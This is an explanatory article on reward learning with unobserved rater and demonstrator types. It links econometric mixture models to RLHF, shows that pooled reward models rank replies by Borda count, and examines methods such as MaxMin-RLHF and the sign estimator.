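# Latent types of demonstrators and raters in reward learning

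## Choices, rewards and unobserved types

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want by watching them act or asking them to compare outputs. Developers usually fit one description of what people want to everybody's data. A latent type is a class of people who want the same things, where the data doesn't record who belongs to the class. A model with latent types allows for several descriptions, and estimates from the data how common each one is and which people it fits.

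Suppose two people rate a chatbot's replies. In each of forty comparisons, both see a two-sentence reply and a two-page reply to the same question. One always picks the short reply and the other always picks the long one, so the developer has to train one reward model on forty votes for brevity and forty for length. Equal scores for short and long replies fit these votes as well as any single set of scores can, but they describe neither person. Two raters who tossed a coin each time would, on average, have led the developer to the same scores. To distinguish firm, opposed tastes from indifference, the developer needs to know who cast which vote, because the totals can be the same in both cases.

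### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

A reward function scores outcomes by how much someone wants them. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. This works well in chess because the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. But nobody knows how to write down the reward for scrambling an egg or answering a medical question.

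Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is a way to estimate a reward function from a record of someone already doing a task. The record contains the situations this person, called the demonstrator, met and the actions they took, and the goal is to find a reward function that would explain those actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Google's engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

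Developers of language models mostly ask for comparisons instead. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written answers. They then show raters pairs of replies to the same prompt and fit a reward function to the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model, which is now the policy, to write replies that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. A large part of the method's appeal is that raters often find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an ideal one.

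The second stage needs a formula that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90 percent. Adding ten points to every reply's reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. Fitting the model means choosing the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) identifies this model as a binary logit, which economists have long applied to choices such as whether to drive or take the bus.

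### One formula from two fields

Demonstrations need a longer formula because an action affects what the demonstrator can do next. The standard framework is the Markov decision process. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a, receives reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A perfect optimizer in this framework almost always has one best action in each state. In real records, different people choose different actions in the same state, and so does the same person on different visits. A model that puts all its probability on the best action therefore assigns zero probability to nearly every real dataset and cannot be fitted to it.

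Economists who study dynamic discrete choice (sequences of choices among a few options) solved this by supposing that the analyst sees less than the person does. John Rust took the step in 1987, extending Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices. The person's reward for an action becomes r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the person observes and the analyst does not. The person still picks the best action every time. The choices only look random from outside. If the shocks are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution, the type I extreme value distribution, the probability of each action has a simple form:

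π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards, excluding the current shock. V(s) is the expected value of state s before the person sees the shocks there. The scale σ measures the size of the shocks. As σ shrinks toward zero, the person almost always takes the action with the highest Q, and as it grows, the choice approaches a uniform draw. Economists call the first line a multinomial logit, and computer scientists call it a softmax. Researchers choose this shock distribution largely for convenience, because normally distributed shocks yield no such closed formula.

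Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equations in 2010 from another starting point. Suppose the analyst describes behavior by a list of features, such as miles driven and hills climbed, and computes the demonstrators' average total for each. Many policies reproduce those averages. Ziebart's group proposed choosing the one with the highest causal entropy, meaning the most random one, because this choice adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require. Solving this problem gives each feature a multiplier. The multipliers are the weights of a reward function that is linear in the features, and the resulting policy is the softmax above, with Q and V defined in the same way.

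The analyst fits the model by raising the weight on a feature when demonstrators show more of it than the model predicts, lowering it when they show less, and stopping when the predictions match the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust point out that this procedure also maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrators' choices. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result and nobody discounts the future, the probability of a whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The odds between two trajectories then depend only on the difference in their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry model. An earlier version of the method, applied to Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes that the researchers had held back for testing.

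Economics and inverse reinforcement learning still disagree about where the randomness in choices comes from. Economists attribute it to circumstances missing from the dataset. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person, or at least the model of the person, randomizes. Rawat and Rust find the second account hard to justify as economics, since people have no obvious reason to care how random their own policy is. The disagreement doesn't change the predicted probabilities for a single dataset, but it matters when we ask how long an unobserved influence lasts. In the standard formula, shocks are independent across choices given the state. A rater who likes short replies today will probably like them tomorrow, but the formula can't represent a taste that persists.

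### Why economists added types

Labor economists encountered this gap in employment records. People without a job last year are more likely than others to be without one this year. Unemployment may itself damage a person's prospects, or some people may have lasting traits, recorded or not, that make them more likely to be unemployed every year. The difference matters for policy because a temporary job program has lasting benefits under the first explanation and much smaller ones under the second.

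Ignoring the traits can mislead an analyst. Suppose half of a group of unemployed workers have a 50 percent chance of finding a job each month and the other half have a 10 percent chance, and that these chances never change. In the first month, 30 percent of the group find work. Workers with the higher chance leave the group faster, so the others make up a growing share of it, and the rate drops to 24 percent in the second month and 19 percent in the third. An analyst who assumed that all the workers had the same chance would wrongly conclude that long unemployment makes people less employable.

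Data from a single moment cannot show which explanation is right. By the early 1950s, statisticians studying accident proneness had shown that a table of how many people had how many accidents is consistent with either explanation, so they needed each person's history. Economists call such histories panel data, which record several choices for each person under that person's identifier.

Even with panel data, the analyst must decide how the unseen traits vary across people. Analysts conventionally assumed a familiar distribution, often just out of habit or for ease of computation. Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, showed that in models of how long a spell such as unemployment lasts, the estimates of interest were very sensitive to the chosen distribution. They proposed estimating the distribution from the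 data along with the model's other parameters. On a sample of unemployed workers, their estimator, unlike the conventional ones, gave results in line with standard theories of job search.

Types enter through Singer and Heckman's estimator, which approximates the unknown distribution by a discrete mixture, a set of separate points with a share of the population at each. They adapted the computing strategy from Lindsay's 1983 work, and according to *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* it offers a systematic way to find both the location and the number of the points. But according to *Estimating a Semi-Parametric Duration Model without Specifying Heterogeneity*, nobody had worked out how quickly the estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, or how they are distributed around it, and ordinary margins of error require both.

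The points in such a mixture may not correspond to real kinds of people. Even if tastes vary smoothly, a handful of points could approximate their distribution well, so a good fit with three types is weak evidence that the population has three natural groups.

Types became a standard part of larger models of choice in the following decade. Wolpin and Keane (1995), in *The Career Decisions of Young Men*, used eleven years of observations on a sample of young American men to estimate how they chose among school, work and different occupations. The model, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1997, assumes the men belong to a small number of unobserved types that differ in their initial skills and tastes. It fitted the men's school attendance, jobs and wages closely, and forecast their later decisions reasonably well. A type in this model represents whatever a young man started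 with that the survey did not record and that kept affecting his choices.

### The likelihood of a panel with types

A mixture model turns the idea into a formula. Each person belongs to one of K types, and nobody records which. The likelihood, meaning the probability that the model assigns to everything the analyst observed, is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ wₖ ∏ₜ πₖ(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

The index i runs over people, k over types, and t over one person's choices. At choice t, person i faced state sᵢₜ and took action aᵢₜ. πₖ gives the choice probabilities of someone with type k's reward function, usually through the softmax above. The share of the population that belongs to type k is wₖ, and the shares add up to one. For comparisons, sᵢₜ is the pair of replies, aᵢₜ is the rater's pick, and πₖ is the Bradley–Terry formula with type k's rewards.

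It is easiest to read from the inside out. For one person and one supposed type, multiply together the probabilities of all the choices that person made. Do the same for every type, weight each product by the type's share, and add. That sum is the person's contribution, and the likelihood multiplies the contributions of all the people. (Demonstrations also involve the probabilities of moving between states. If these are the same for every type, they multiply the whole expression by a constant and have no effect on the estimated rewards.)

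The sum over types is outside the product over one person's choices, so each person has a single type for the whole record. If the sum were inside the product, each choice would come from a freshly drawn type, and it would no longer matter which choices belonged to the same person.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, one that picks the short reply over the long one 90 percent of the time and one that picks it 10 percent of the time. A pooled model, which fits one reward function to everyone's data, would put the probability of a short pick at one half. If a rater picks the short reply four times out of four, the probability of that record is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, under the pooled model and ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.33, under the mixture. A rater who picks each length twice is evidence for the pooled model, because the probability of those picks in a given order is 0.06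 under the pooled model and only 0.008 under the mixture. With a single comparison per rater, both models put the probability of a short pick at one half, and adding more raters would not help distinguish them.

The same calculation gives the type probability, which is the chance, given a person's data, that the person belongs to a given type. It equals that type's term in the sum divided by the whole sum. For the rater who picked the short reply four times, the probability of belonging to the type that likes short replies is above 99.9 percent. In practice the analyst doesn't know the rewards or the shares beforehand and has to estimate them together with the type probabilities. Analysts commonly use the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the type probabilities and estimating the rewards and shares.

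### From workers to raters

Little in this formula is specific to careers. In reward learning, the people are demonstrators or raters, and the choices are trajectories or comparisons. Rawat notes that a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so a rater who compares two chatbot replies is comparing two trajectories. Some recent work combines the two traditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang, who used neural networks to estimate readers' rewards from the text of each chapter and allowed for unrecorded differences among readers. Those differences affected the commercial advice, because free access could lead readers with a high willingness to pay through weaker episodes and on to later purchases.

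RLHF research uses a broader term, hidden context, for what the analyst cannot see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines it as any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The paper writes a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the alternative and z is the hidden context, and treats z as a random draw from some distribution. A rater's identity is hidden context whenever developers combine the data anonymously. The day of the week is also hidden context if it affects the answers, as are the instructions if some raters judged helpfulness, others judged harmlessness, and nobody kept the labels. Momentary error counts too. Hidden context therefore includes both an economist's shock, which changes with every choice, and a type, which stays with the person.

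Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose a great deal because they needed the information to see how they could afford college.

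Several conditions that made types workable in economics hold less well in AI. Wolpin and Keane had eleven years of each man's history, whereas a rater may supply only a few comparisons, each on a different prompt. The example above shows how little can be inferred from a single answer. Rater identifiers are also often missing. In the standard reward modeling dataset, as Liu and colleagues define it, each entry has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, but no index for the person who chose. Without that index, choices cannot be grouped by rater, as the panel likelihood requires before summing over types.

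A chatbot's possible replies are also practically endless, whereas a young man in a career model chooses among a few options. A reward model describes each reply by a list of numbers taken from the language model, 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and each additional type needs its own full set of weights. Ten comparisons from one rater give information about at most ten combinations of those weights. Any model that learns about individual raters therefore has to get most of its information from other raters, which requires an assumption about who resembles whom.

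The purpose differs too. An economist who forecasts the effect of a tuition subsidy can report the total response across all types, but a chatbot has to send one reply to one person, whose type it may not know.

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in different ways. Standard RLHF fits a pooled model, with one reward function for everyone. Some researchers keep a single reward function but correct it for disagreement in the data, without trying to tell raters apart. Others fix a small number of types in advance, fit a reward function to each, and sort people among them. A related approach infers the number of types from the data. Some researchers let the reward function change partway through one person's behavior, so that a type describes a stretch of activity rather than a person. Still others treat tastes as continuous instead of using separate classes, and model each person's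 reward as a weighted combination of a small set of shared reward functions, called a basis.

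## Fitting one reward function to everyone

Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the pooled model of standard RLHF amounts to a logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. The input for each comparison is the difference between the two replies' features, and the regression finds the weights that best predict which reply won.

### The case for pooling

Pooling works on datasets that have no rater identifiers, where the panel likelihood can't be computed, and the developer doesn't have to store a profile of anyone's tastes. It also makes good use of scarce data, because every comparison helps to estimate the same weights. Ten comparisons from one rater provide little information about thousands of weights, but a hundred thousand comparisons from ten thousand raters can provide a good deal. Sorting those raters into five equal types would leave only a fifth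 of the data for estimating each type's weights. If the raters mostly want the same things and differ only through haste or mood, sorting them would reduce accuracy without any benefit.

A theorem also supports pooling in some cases. Let ū(a) be the average utility of reply a over the hidden context, and let the residual ε(a) = u(a, z) − ū(a) be how far one person on one occasion departs from that average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (their Theorem 3.2) that the pooled model ranks replies by average utility if the residuals are independent across replies and have the same distribution for every reply. The theorem also requires that even a small gap in average utility changes some choices, which is true of normal, uniform and most other familiar distributions.

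Suppose reply a has a higher average utility than reply b. The residuals of a and b have the same spread, so a beats any third reply at least as often as b does. Reply a also beats b more than half the time, so its overall win rate is higher. The pooled model ranks replies by overall win rate, for reasons given below, so it scores a above b.

Raters can disagree sharply about individual replies and still meet this condition, provided that their disagreements follow the same pattern for every reply and a rater's reaction to one reply doesn't help predict their reaction to another. The economist's shock, drawn independently for each option, meets the condition, and so does an older model in which people misjudge every option by a normally distributed error.

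A rater's lasting preference usually violates the condition. Someone who likes brevity has positive residuals for all short replies, so the residuals are not independent. The spread of the residuals is also likely to vary, since people will disagree more about an answer on abortion than one on boiling rice. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. If one rater casts forty votes for brevity and another casts forty for length, equal scores are the correct average if both care equally strongly.

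### Ranking replies by how often they win

Without that condition, the pooled model still computes something definite. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places lower. For comparison data, the count is an average win rate:

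BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_c p(a, c)

Here n is the number of replies and p(a, c) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to c. The sum includes a itself, with p(a, a) = ½. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can give each reply any score.

The proof starts from the condition for a maximum of the likelihood. Setting the derivative with respect to the score r(a) to zero gives

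Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where σ is the logistic function. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for a against the whole field, and the right side is n times its Borda count. Now define G(x) = Σ_c σ(x − r(c)). This is one function, the same for every reply, and it increases with x. Since G(r(a)) equals n times BC(a) for every reply a, a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and the reverse. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to make sure that a solution exists. The penalty adds another increasing term to G and leaves the argument intact.)

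They also construct a population in which the Borda count departs from average utility. It has three kinds of people and three replies, with these utilities:

| Share of people | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Reply a has by far the highest average utility, and 60 percent of people prefer it to each of the other two. But the pooled model gives b the highest reward, because b beats c 90 percent of the time and a beats c only 60 percent. If the developer had left c out of the comparisons, a would have come first. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the raters saw, and in RLHF those usually come from the language model the developer is training.

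A simulation in the same paper shows the pattern on a larger scale. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility to everyone is its number. From 0.8 upward, half the people get twice the number and the other half get nothing, so the average utility is still the number itself. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count and diverged from average utility, so pooling penalized the options that divided people. By the definition of the Borda count, an option just under 0.8 scores about 0.9, while the option at 1, which is the best on average, scores 0.55.

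The Pell Grant chatbot fails for a related reason. With only two options, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote. Suppose 80 percent of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent have low incomes and gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 but wins only a fifth of the comparisons, so the pooled model scores it below leaving the grant out, and would do so even if the low-income customers gained 1,000.

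More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a reply with its rank, meaning the share of all replies that the person likes less, and then averages these ranks over people. Ranks leave out how much anyone cares, which hurts the low-income students. But they also limit the influence of people with extreme tastes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a small group with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Using ranks also avoids having to decide whether one person's unit of utility equals another's.

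Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by lying under the Borda count, and raters have the same incentive. In the table, honest answers give b the top score, although the 60 percent of raters who value reply a at 10 value b at only 3. If a fifth of these raters falsely report that they prefer c to b, b's win rate against c drops from 90 to 78 percent, its Borda count drops to 0.56, and a moves into first place with 0.57. One rater among thousands could hardly change the result alone, and would have to guess how the others were voting. The danger is greater when a few raters supply much of the data or when a group coordinates.

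The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the Borda count is harder to see in real reward models because developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and the reward function has to generalize across prompts and replies through a limited set of parameters. Most pairs of replies are never compared, and a reply's score depends partly on comparisons between other replies with similar features. The theorem therefore describes the method's tendency but cannot predict a particular reward model's exact scores.

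### How much a strong preference counts

To find out what pooling does when features do matter, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that each rater has a vector of weights β on the features of a reply. The reward for that rater is the weighted sum of the features, and the rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. If X is the difference in features between two replies, the rater picks the first with probability σ(β·X). A pooled model fits one vector b to everyone. Setting the derivative of its likelihood to zero gives

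E[σ(b·X) X] = E[σ(β·X) X]

with averages over comparisons on the left and over comparisons and raters on the right.

Now suppose that X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For such an X, a result called Stein's lemma lets us replace an average of g(X) X by Σ times the average gradient of g. The gradient of σ(β·X) with respect to X is σ′(β·X) β. Applying the lemma to both sides and canceling Σ leaves

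E[σ′(b·X)] b = E_β[w(β) β], where w(β) = E_X[σ′(β·X)]

The factor in front of b is positive, so b points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's tastes, with weights w(β). A developer who wanted average utility would need equal weights. But σ′ equals σ(1 − σ), the variance of a choice made with probability σ. This variance is 0.25 for a coin toss and nearly zero for a near-certain choice, so a rater's β receives less weight the more predictable that rater's choices are.

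If the difference in reward between two replies has a standard deviation of 1 for one rater and 10 for another, their weights are about 0.207 and 0.039. The second rater then has only 1.9 times as much influence on the pooled fit as the first, compared with ten times as much in a true average.

A person's influence on the pooled fit, w(β)β, grows with the strength of their preferences and then levels off, much as the Borda count would lead us to expect. For large β, the weight w(β) falls in inverse proportion to the length of β, so the product approaches a fixed length, about 0.4 if the features are independent with unit variance. Aouad and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that w(β)β shrinks to zero as preferences grow stronger, and that the pooled fit ignores the people who care most.

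The distortion remains even when tastes are balanced around their average. In an example from the paper's appendix, half of the raters put weights (2, −1) on two features and the other half put (0, 1). On average, the raters like the first feature and are neutral about the second. Those who dislike the second feature have firmer preferences overall, so their dislike counts for less than the other half's liking. By the formula, the pooled fit gives the second feature a positive weight, about 23 percent of the weight on the first.

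Feature differences in a real language model won't be exactly normal, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size. Aouad and colleagues built 200 artificial raters from survey interviews with real people and had them judge pairs of chatbot answers. The pooled fit ordered about 12 percent of the pairs differently from average utility. They designed their sign estimator, a change to the fitting procedure, to reduce that error.

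Their simplest example needs no features at all. People choose between an option and an alternative that is worth 0 to everyone. For 70 percent of people the option is worth 1, and for the other 30 percent it is worth −3. The average utility is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2

so the option makes the population worse off on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the larger group choose the option with probability σ(1), or about 0.731, and people in the smaller group choose it with probability σ(−3), or about 0.047. Over the whole population, the rate is

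0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.526

Because an option wins slightly more than half the time, the pooled model assigns it a reward of about 0.10. The sign is wrong, and more data from the same population would only make the developer more confident in this error.

With a loss of 3, the fitted reward has the wrong sign whenever the larger group makes up between about 66 and 75 percent of the population. Larger losses make the error larger. The 30 percent's probability of choosing the option can't fall below zero however much they lose, so the overall rate stays above 0.7 × 0.731, or about 0.51. If they lost 100 each, average utility would be −29.3 and the fitted reward would still be positive. If the developer could see several choices per person, the two groups would be easy to tell apart, because one takes the option about three times in four and the other about one time in twenty.

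The example's conclusion depends on how we interpret the −3. Choices reveal the size of a utility only relative to the size of the momentary shocks, and the model assumes that everyone's shocks are equally large. If the 30 percent are more attentive raters who make fewer slips, their consistency reflects care as well as strength of dislike, and −0.2 overstates the harm. Even repeated choices wouldn't separate strong feelings from careful answers without a further assumption.

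### Minorities and the impossibility result

In both lines of theory so far, pooling can fail people who care a great deal. Small groups face a more basic problem, because they cast fewer votes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested this with GPT-4 playing the raters. They instructed one group of simulated raters to choose the response that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other to choose the response that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The prompts came from GPT4-Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots, and the base model was Tulu2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They then fitted a single reward model to mixtures of the two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices on test data:

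| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

The reward model's accuracy at predicting the minority's choices drops most between majority-to-minority ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, from 0.704 to 0.488. By 10:1 it is 0.42, which is worse than chance. Accuracy for the majority rises only about five points over the same range.

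The total column is the unweighted average of the other two, so both groups count equally whatever their size. Weighted by each group's share of the training data, accuracy is 0.689 at 10:1, slightly higher than the 0.686 at 1:1. A developer who checked accuracy on new data with the same mix of raters would see no sign of a problem.

Real groups of raters may well differ less than these two, since the experimenters wrote the instructions to conflict. Even so, these two groups seem to have agreed fairly often. When they disagree about a pair, a single reward model can be right for only one of them, so its accuracies for the two groups would add up to 1 if they disagreed about every pair. At a 1:1 ratio the accuracies add up to 1.37, so if both groups judged the same pairs, they must have made the same choice on at least 37 percent of them.

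In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority of 80 percent that preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20 percent that preferred short ones. A short, positive review would have pleased both groups, but RLHF with a single reward model produced strongly positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The paper proposes training for whichever group is worst off.

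Chakraborty and colleagues also set out to prove that a single reward must fail diverse groups, and they call the theorem an impossibility result. It rests on a lower bound for the distance between the pooled reward's parameters φ and the parameters φᵤ that suit group u. In the appendix to the first version of the paper, the bound is

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ (1/2D) Σₖ ηₖ TV(pᵤ, pₖ)

where ηₖ is the population share of group k and D is a cap on the size of the features. TV is the total variation distance, which for a single comparison is just the gap between the two groups' probabilities of picking the first reply. If the bound were correct, any group that differed from the others would be guaranteed a poor fit, and the guarantee would grow with the average distance.

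The proof has a gap. The pooled model is fit to the mixture of all the groups' choice probabilities, p = Σₖ ηₖ pₖ, so the relevant distance is from pᵤ to p. The appendix equates this with the average distance from pᵤ to the pₖ by dropping the absolute value signs from the definition of the distance, rearranging the sum, and then treating the signed differences as distances again. The proof needs the distance to the mixture to be at least the average distance, but with the absolute values in place it is at most the average, because differences in opposite directions cancel.

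With two groups, the differences between groups can't cancel, because the mixture lies between the groups, and its distance from group u equals the other group's share times the distance between them. With three groups, they can cancel, and the bound can fail. Suppose a third of raters pick the short reply 90 percent of the time, a third pick it 10 percent of the time, and a third don't care about length. The mixture picks it half the time, which is exactly right for the indifferent third, although each of the other groups is 0.4 away. The bound requires a positive mismatch for the indifferent group, but the true mismatch is zero. The same holds for any number of replies if the two opinionated groups are equally large and have exactly opposite rewards.

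The version in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning has a different bound:

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − ηᵤ)/4D, where ε = TV(pᵤ, pⱼ) − maxₖ TV(pₖ, pⱼ)

The maximum runs over all groups except u, and the bound applies only if ε is positive, so some group j must be farther from u than from any other group. The bound still holds with three or more groups, because the distance from u to the mixture is at least the distance from u to j minus the distance from the mixture to j, and the mixture can be no farther from j than the groups are on average. In the example with three groups, however, the indifferent raters are 0.4 from each opinionated group, and the two opinionated groups are 0.8 from each other. For the indifferent group, ε is therefore −0.4, and the bound does not apply.

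The final theorem converts this mismatch in rewards into a loss under the trained policy, but the published formula gives too large a value. It contains ε(1 − ηᵤ), whereas applying the steps in the original appendix to the new bound gives (ε(1 − ηᵤ))², which is smaller because ε(1 − ηᵤ) is below 1.

The weaker claim that one reward function cannot match two groups with different rewards follows without any of this analysis. The corrected bound adds that the pooled reward will be far from the reward of a small group at the edge of opinion, as in the GPT-4 experiment. However, the pooled reward can exactly match that of a small group that differs from all the others, if the group is in the middle of opinion.

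## Correcting the pooled model without identifying raters

Developers can reduce the errors that come from how they fit the pooled model, which are only some of its errors, without learning who cast which vote. Researchers have proposed several such corrections, and each relies on an assumption about how people differ.

### Siding with the majority on each pair

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues uses a condition under which the majority is always right about average utility. Take two replies a and b, and let Δ = ū(a) − ū(b) be the difference in their average utilities. One rater's own difference is Δ + δ, where δ is how far that rater departs from the average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a randomly chosen rater picks a with probability

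g(Δ) = E[σ(Δ + δ)]

where the average runs over raters. Now suppose that δ is symmetric around zero, so that for everyone who leans toward a by some amount, someone else leans toward b by the same amount. Because σ(δ) + σ(−δ) = 1, two such raters cast one vote for a between them, on average, when Δ is zero. Hence g(0) = ½. Since g increases with Δ, reply a wins more than half the votes exactly when its average utility is higher.

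This condition allows lasting tastes, which the earlier theorem in favor of pooling usually rules out. Some raters can like brevity more than average, as long as equally many like it less by the same amount. Normally distributed tastes, which economists often assume, also satisfy the condition.

However, the paper's general condition is slightly too weak as stated. It requires each reply's residuals to be symmetric, but the proof requires the difference between the two replies' residuals to be symmetric. Suppose three equally common types depart from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on reply a, and by 0, 1 and −1 on reply b. Both lists are symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2, which are not. If the two replies have equal average utility, a wins only 47 percent of the votes, and it would still lose if its average utility were slightly higher than b's. For rewards that are weighted sums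 of features, Aouad and colleagues assume that the whole vector of tastes is symmetric around its mean, which is enough.

As the earlier example with balanced tastes showed, symmetry doesn't rescue the pooled model. It tries to match the size of every majority with a single logistic curve, and an average of different people's logistic curves generally has another shape. The sign estimator avoids the problem by minimizing a different loss:

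L(r) = −E[(2Y − 1) · sign(r(a) − r(b))]

Y is 1 if the rater picked a and 0 if the rater picked b. A comparison adds −1 to the loss if the reward function orders the two replies as the rater did, and +1 if it orders them the other way. If raters pick a with probability p, scoring a higher gives an expected loss of 1 − 2p, and scoring b higher gives 2p − 1. The loss is therefore lowest when the reward function orders every pair as the majority does, and under symmetry a ranking by average utility does this. With the standard loss, by contrast, a vote against the fitted order adds more to the loss the further apart the fitted rewards are.

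If every reply can have its own score, minimizing L amounts to John Kemeny's voting rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the earlier example where the pooled model put reply b ahead of reply a, most people prefer a to b, a to c, and b to c, so the sign estimator would rank the replies a, b, c, in line with average utility.

It recovers only this order, or, for weighted sums of features, the direction of the average weights. The lost scale matters little for weighted sums, because doubling every reward has the same effect in RLHF as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers have to tune anyway. For other reward functions, two sets of scores with the same order can produce different chatbots.

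The estimator also converges slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Most standard estimators converge at a rate of n^(−1/2) and need only four times as much.

The rate is slower because the pairs that determine the direction are close calls. An estimate that is off by a small angle α misorders a share of pairs proportional to α. The majority margins on those pairs are also roughly proportional to α, so the expected loss rises by only about α². The sampling noise over the same pairs is about √(α/n), and setting the two equal gives α ≈ n^(−1/3). This is still much better than the rate for estimating the full distribution of tastes without assuming its shape, which gets worse as the number of features grows.

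Minimizing L exactly is computationally intractable in general, and gradient methods fail because L is flat between jumps, so its gradient there is zero. The researchers therefore replaced sign(t) with the smooth curve 2σ(λt) − 1 and raised λ from 1 to 15 during training.

### The test on simulated raters

To compare the methods, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose average utility they knew, so they used 200 artificial raters, or digital twins, each based on a real person. For each twin, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of the person's answers to about 500 survey questions and had it estimate how likely that person would be to prefer each reply in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted 2,880 feature weights to each twin's probabilities, treated these as the twin's true weights, and simulated votes from them.

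With 200,000 simulated votes, the pooled fit was 63.2 degrees from the true average direction, and the sign estimator was 41.6 degrees from it. (An unrelated direction would typically be about 90 degrees away.) The share of pairs ordered differently from average utility fell from 11.6 percent with the pooled fit to 8.2 percent with the sign estimator. That is a reduction of 29 percent, although the paper's text gives it as about 40 percent. The twins' tastes were not symmetric by design, so the method seems to tolerate some skew.

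On a random question, two twins differed by only about 10 percentage points on average in their probability of picking a given reply. When the researchers multiplied the variance of tastes by 12, the pooled model misordered 18.2 percent of pairs and the sign estimator 11.2 percent. Real raters might disagree in ways that a single language model simulating 200 people doesn't reproduce. The simulated votes also followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which real votes may not.

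The researchers also tried sorting raters into types. They simulated five votes per rater and used a version of the EM algorithm that alternates between assigning each rater entirely to the best-fitting type and refitting each type's reward. They then averaged the types' rewards, weighting each type by its number of raters. Using two types gave a better estimate of the average than the pooled model, but using three or five did worse than using two. The sign estimator beat all of them without using rater identifiers.

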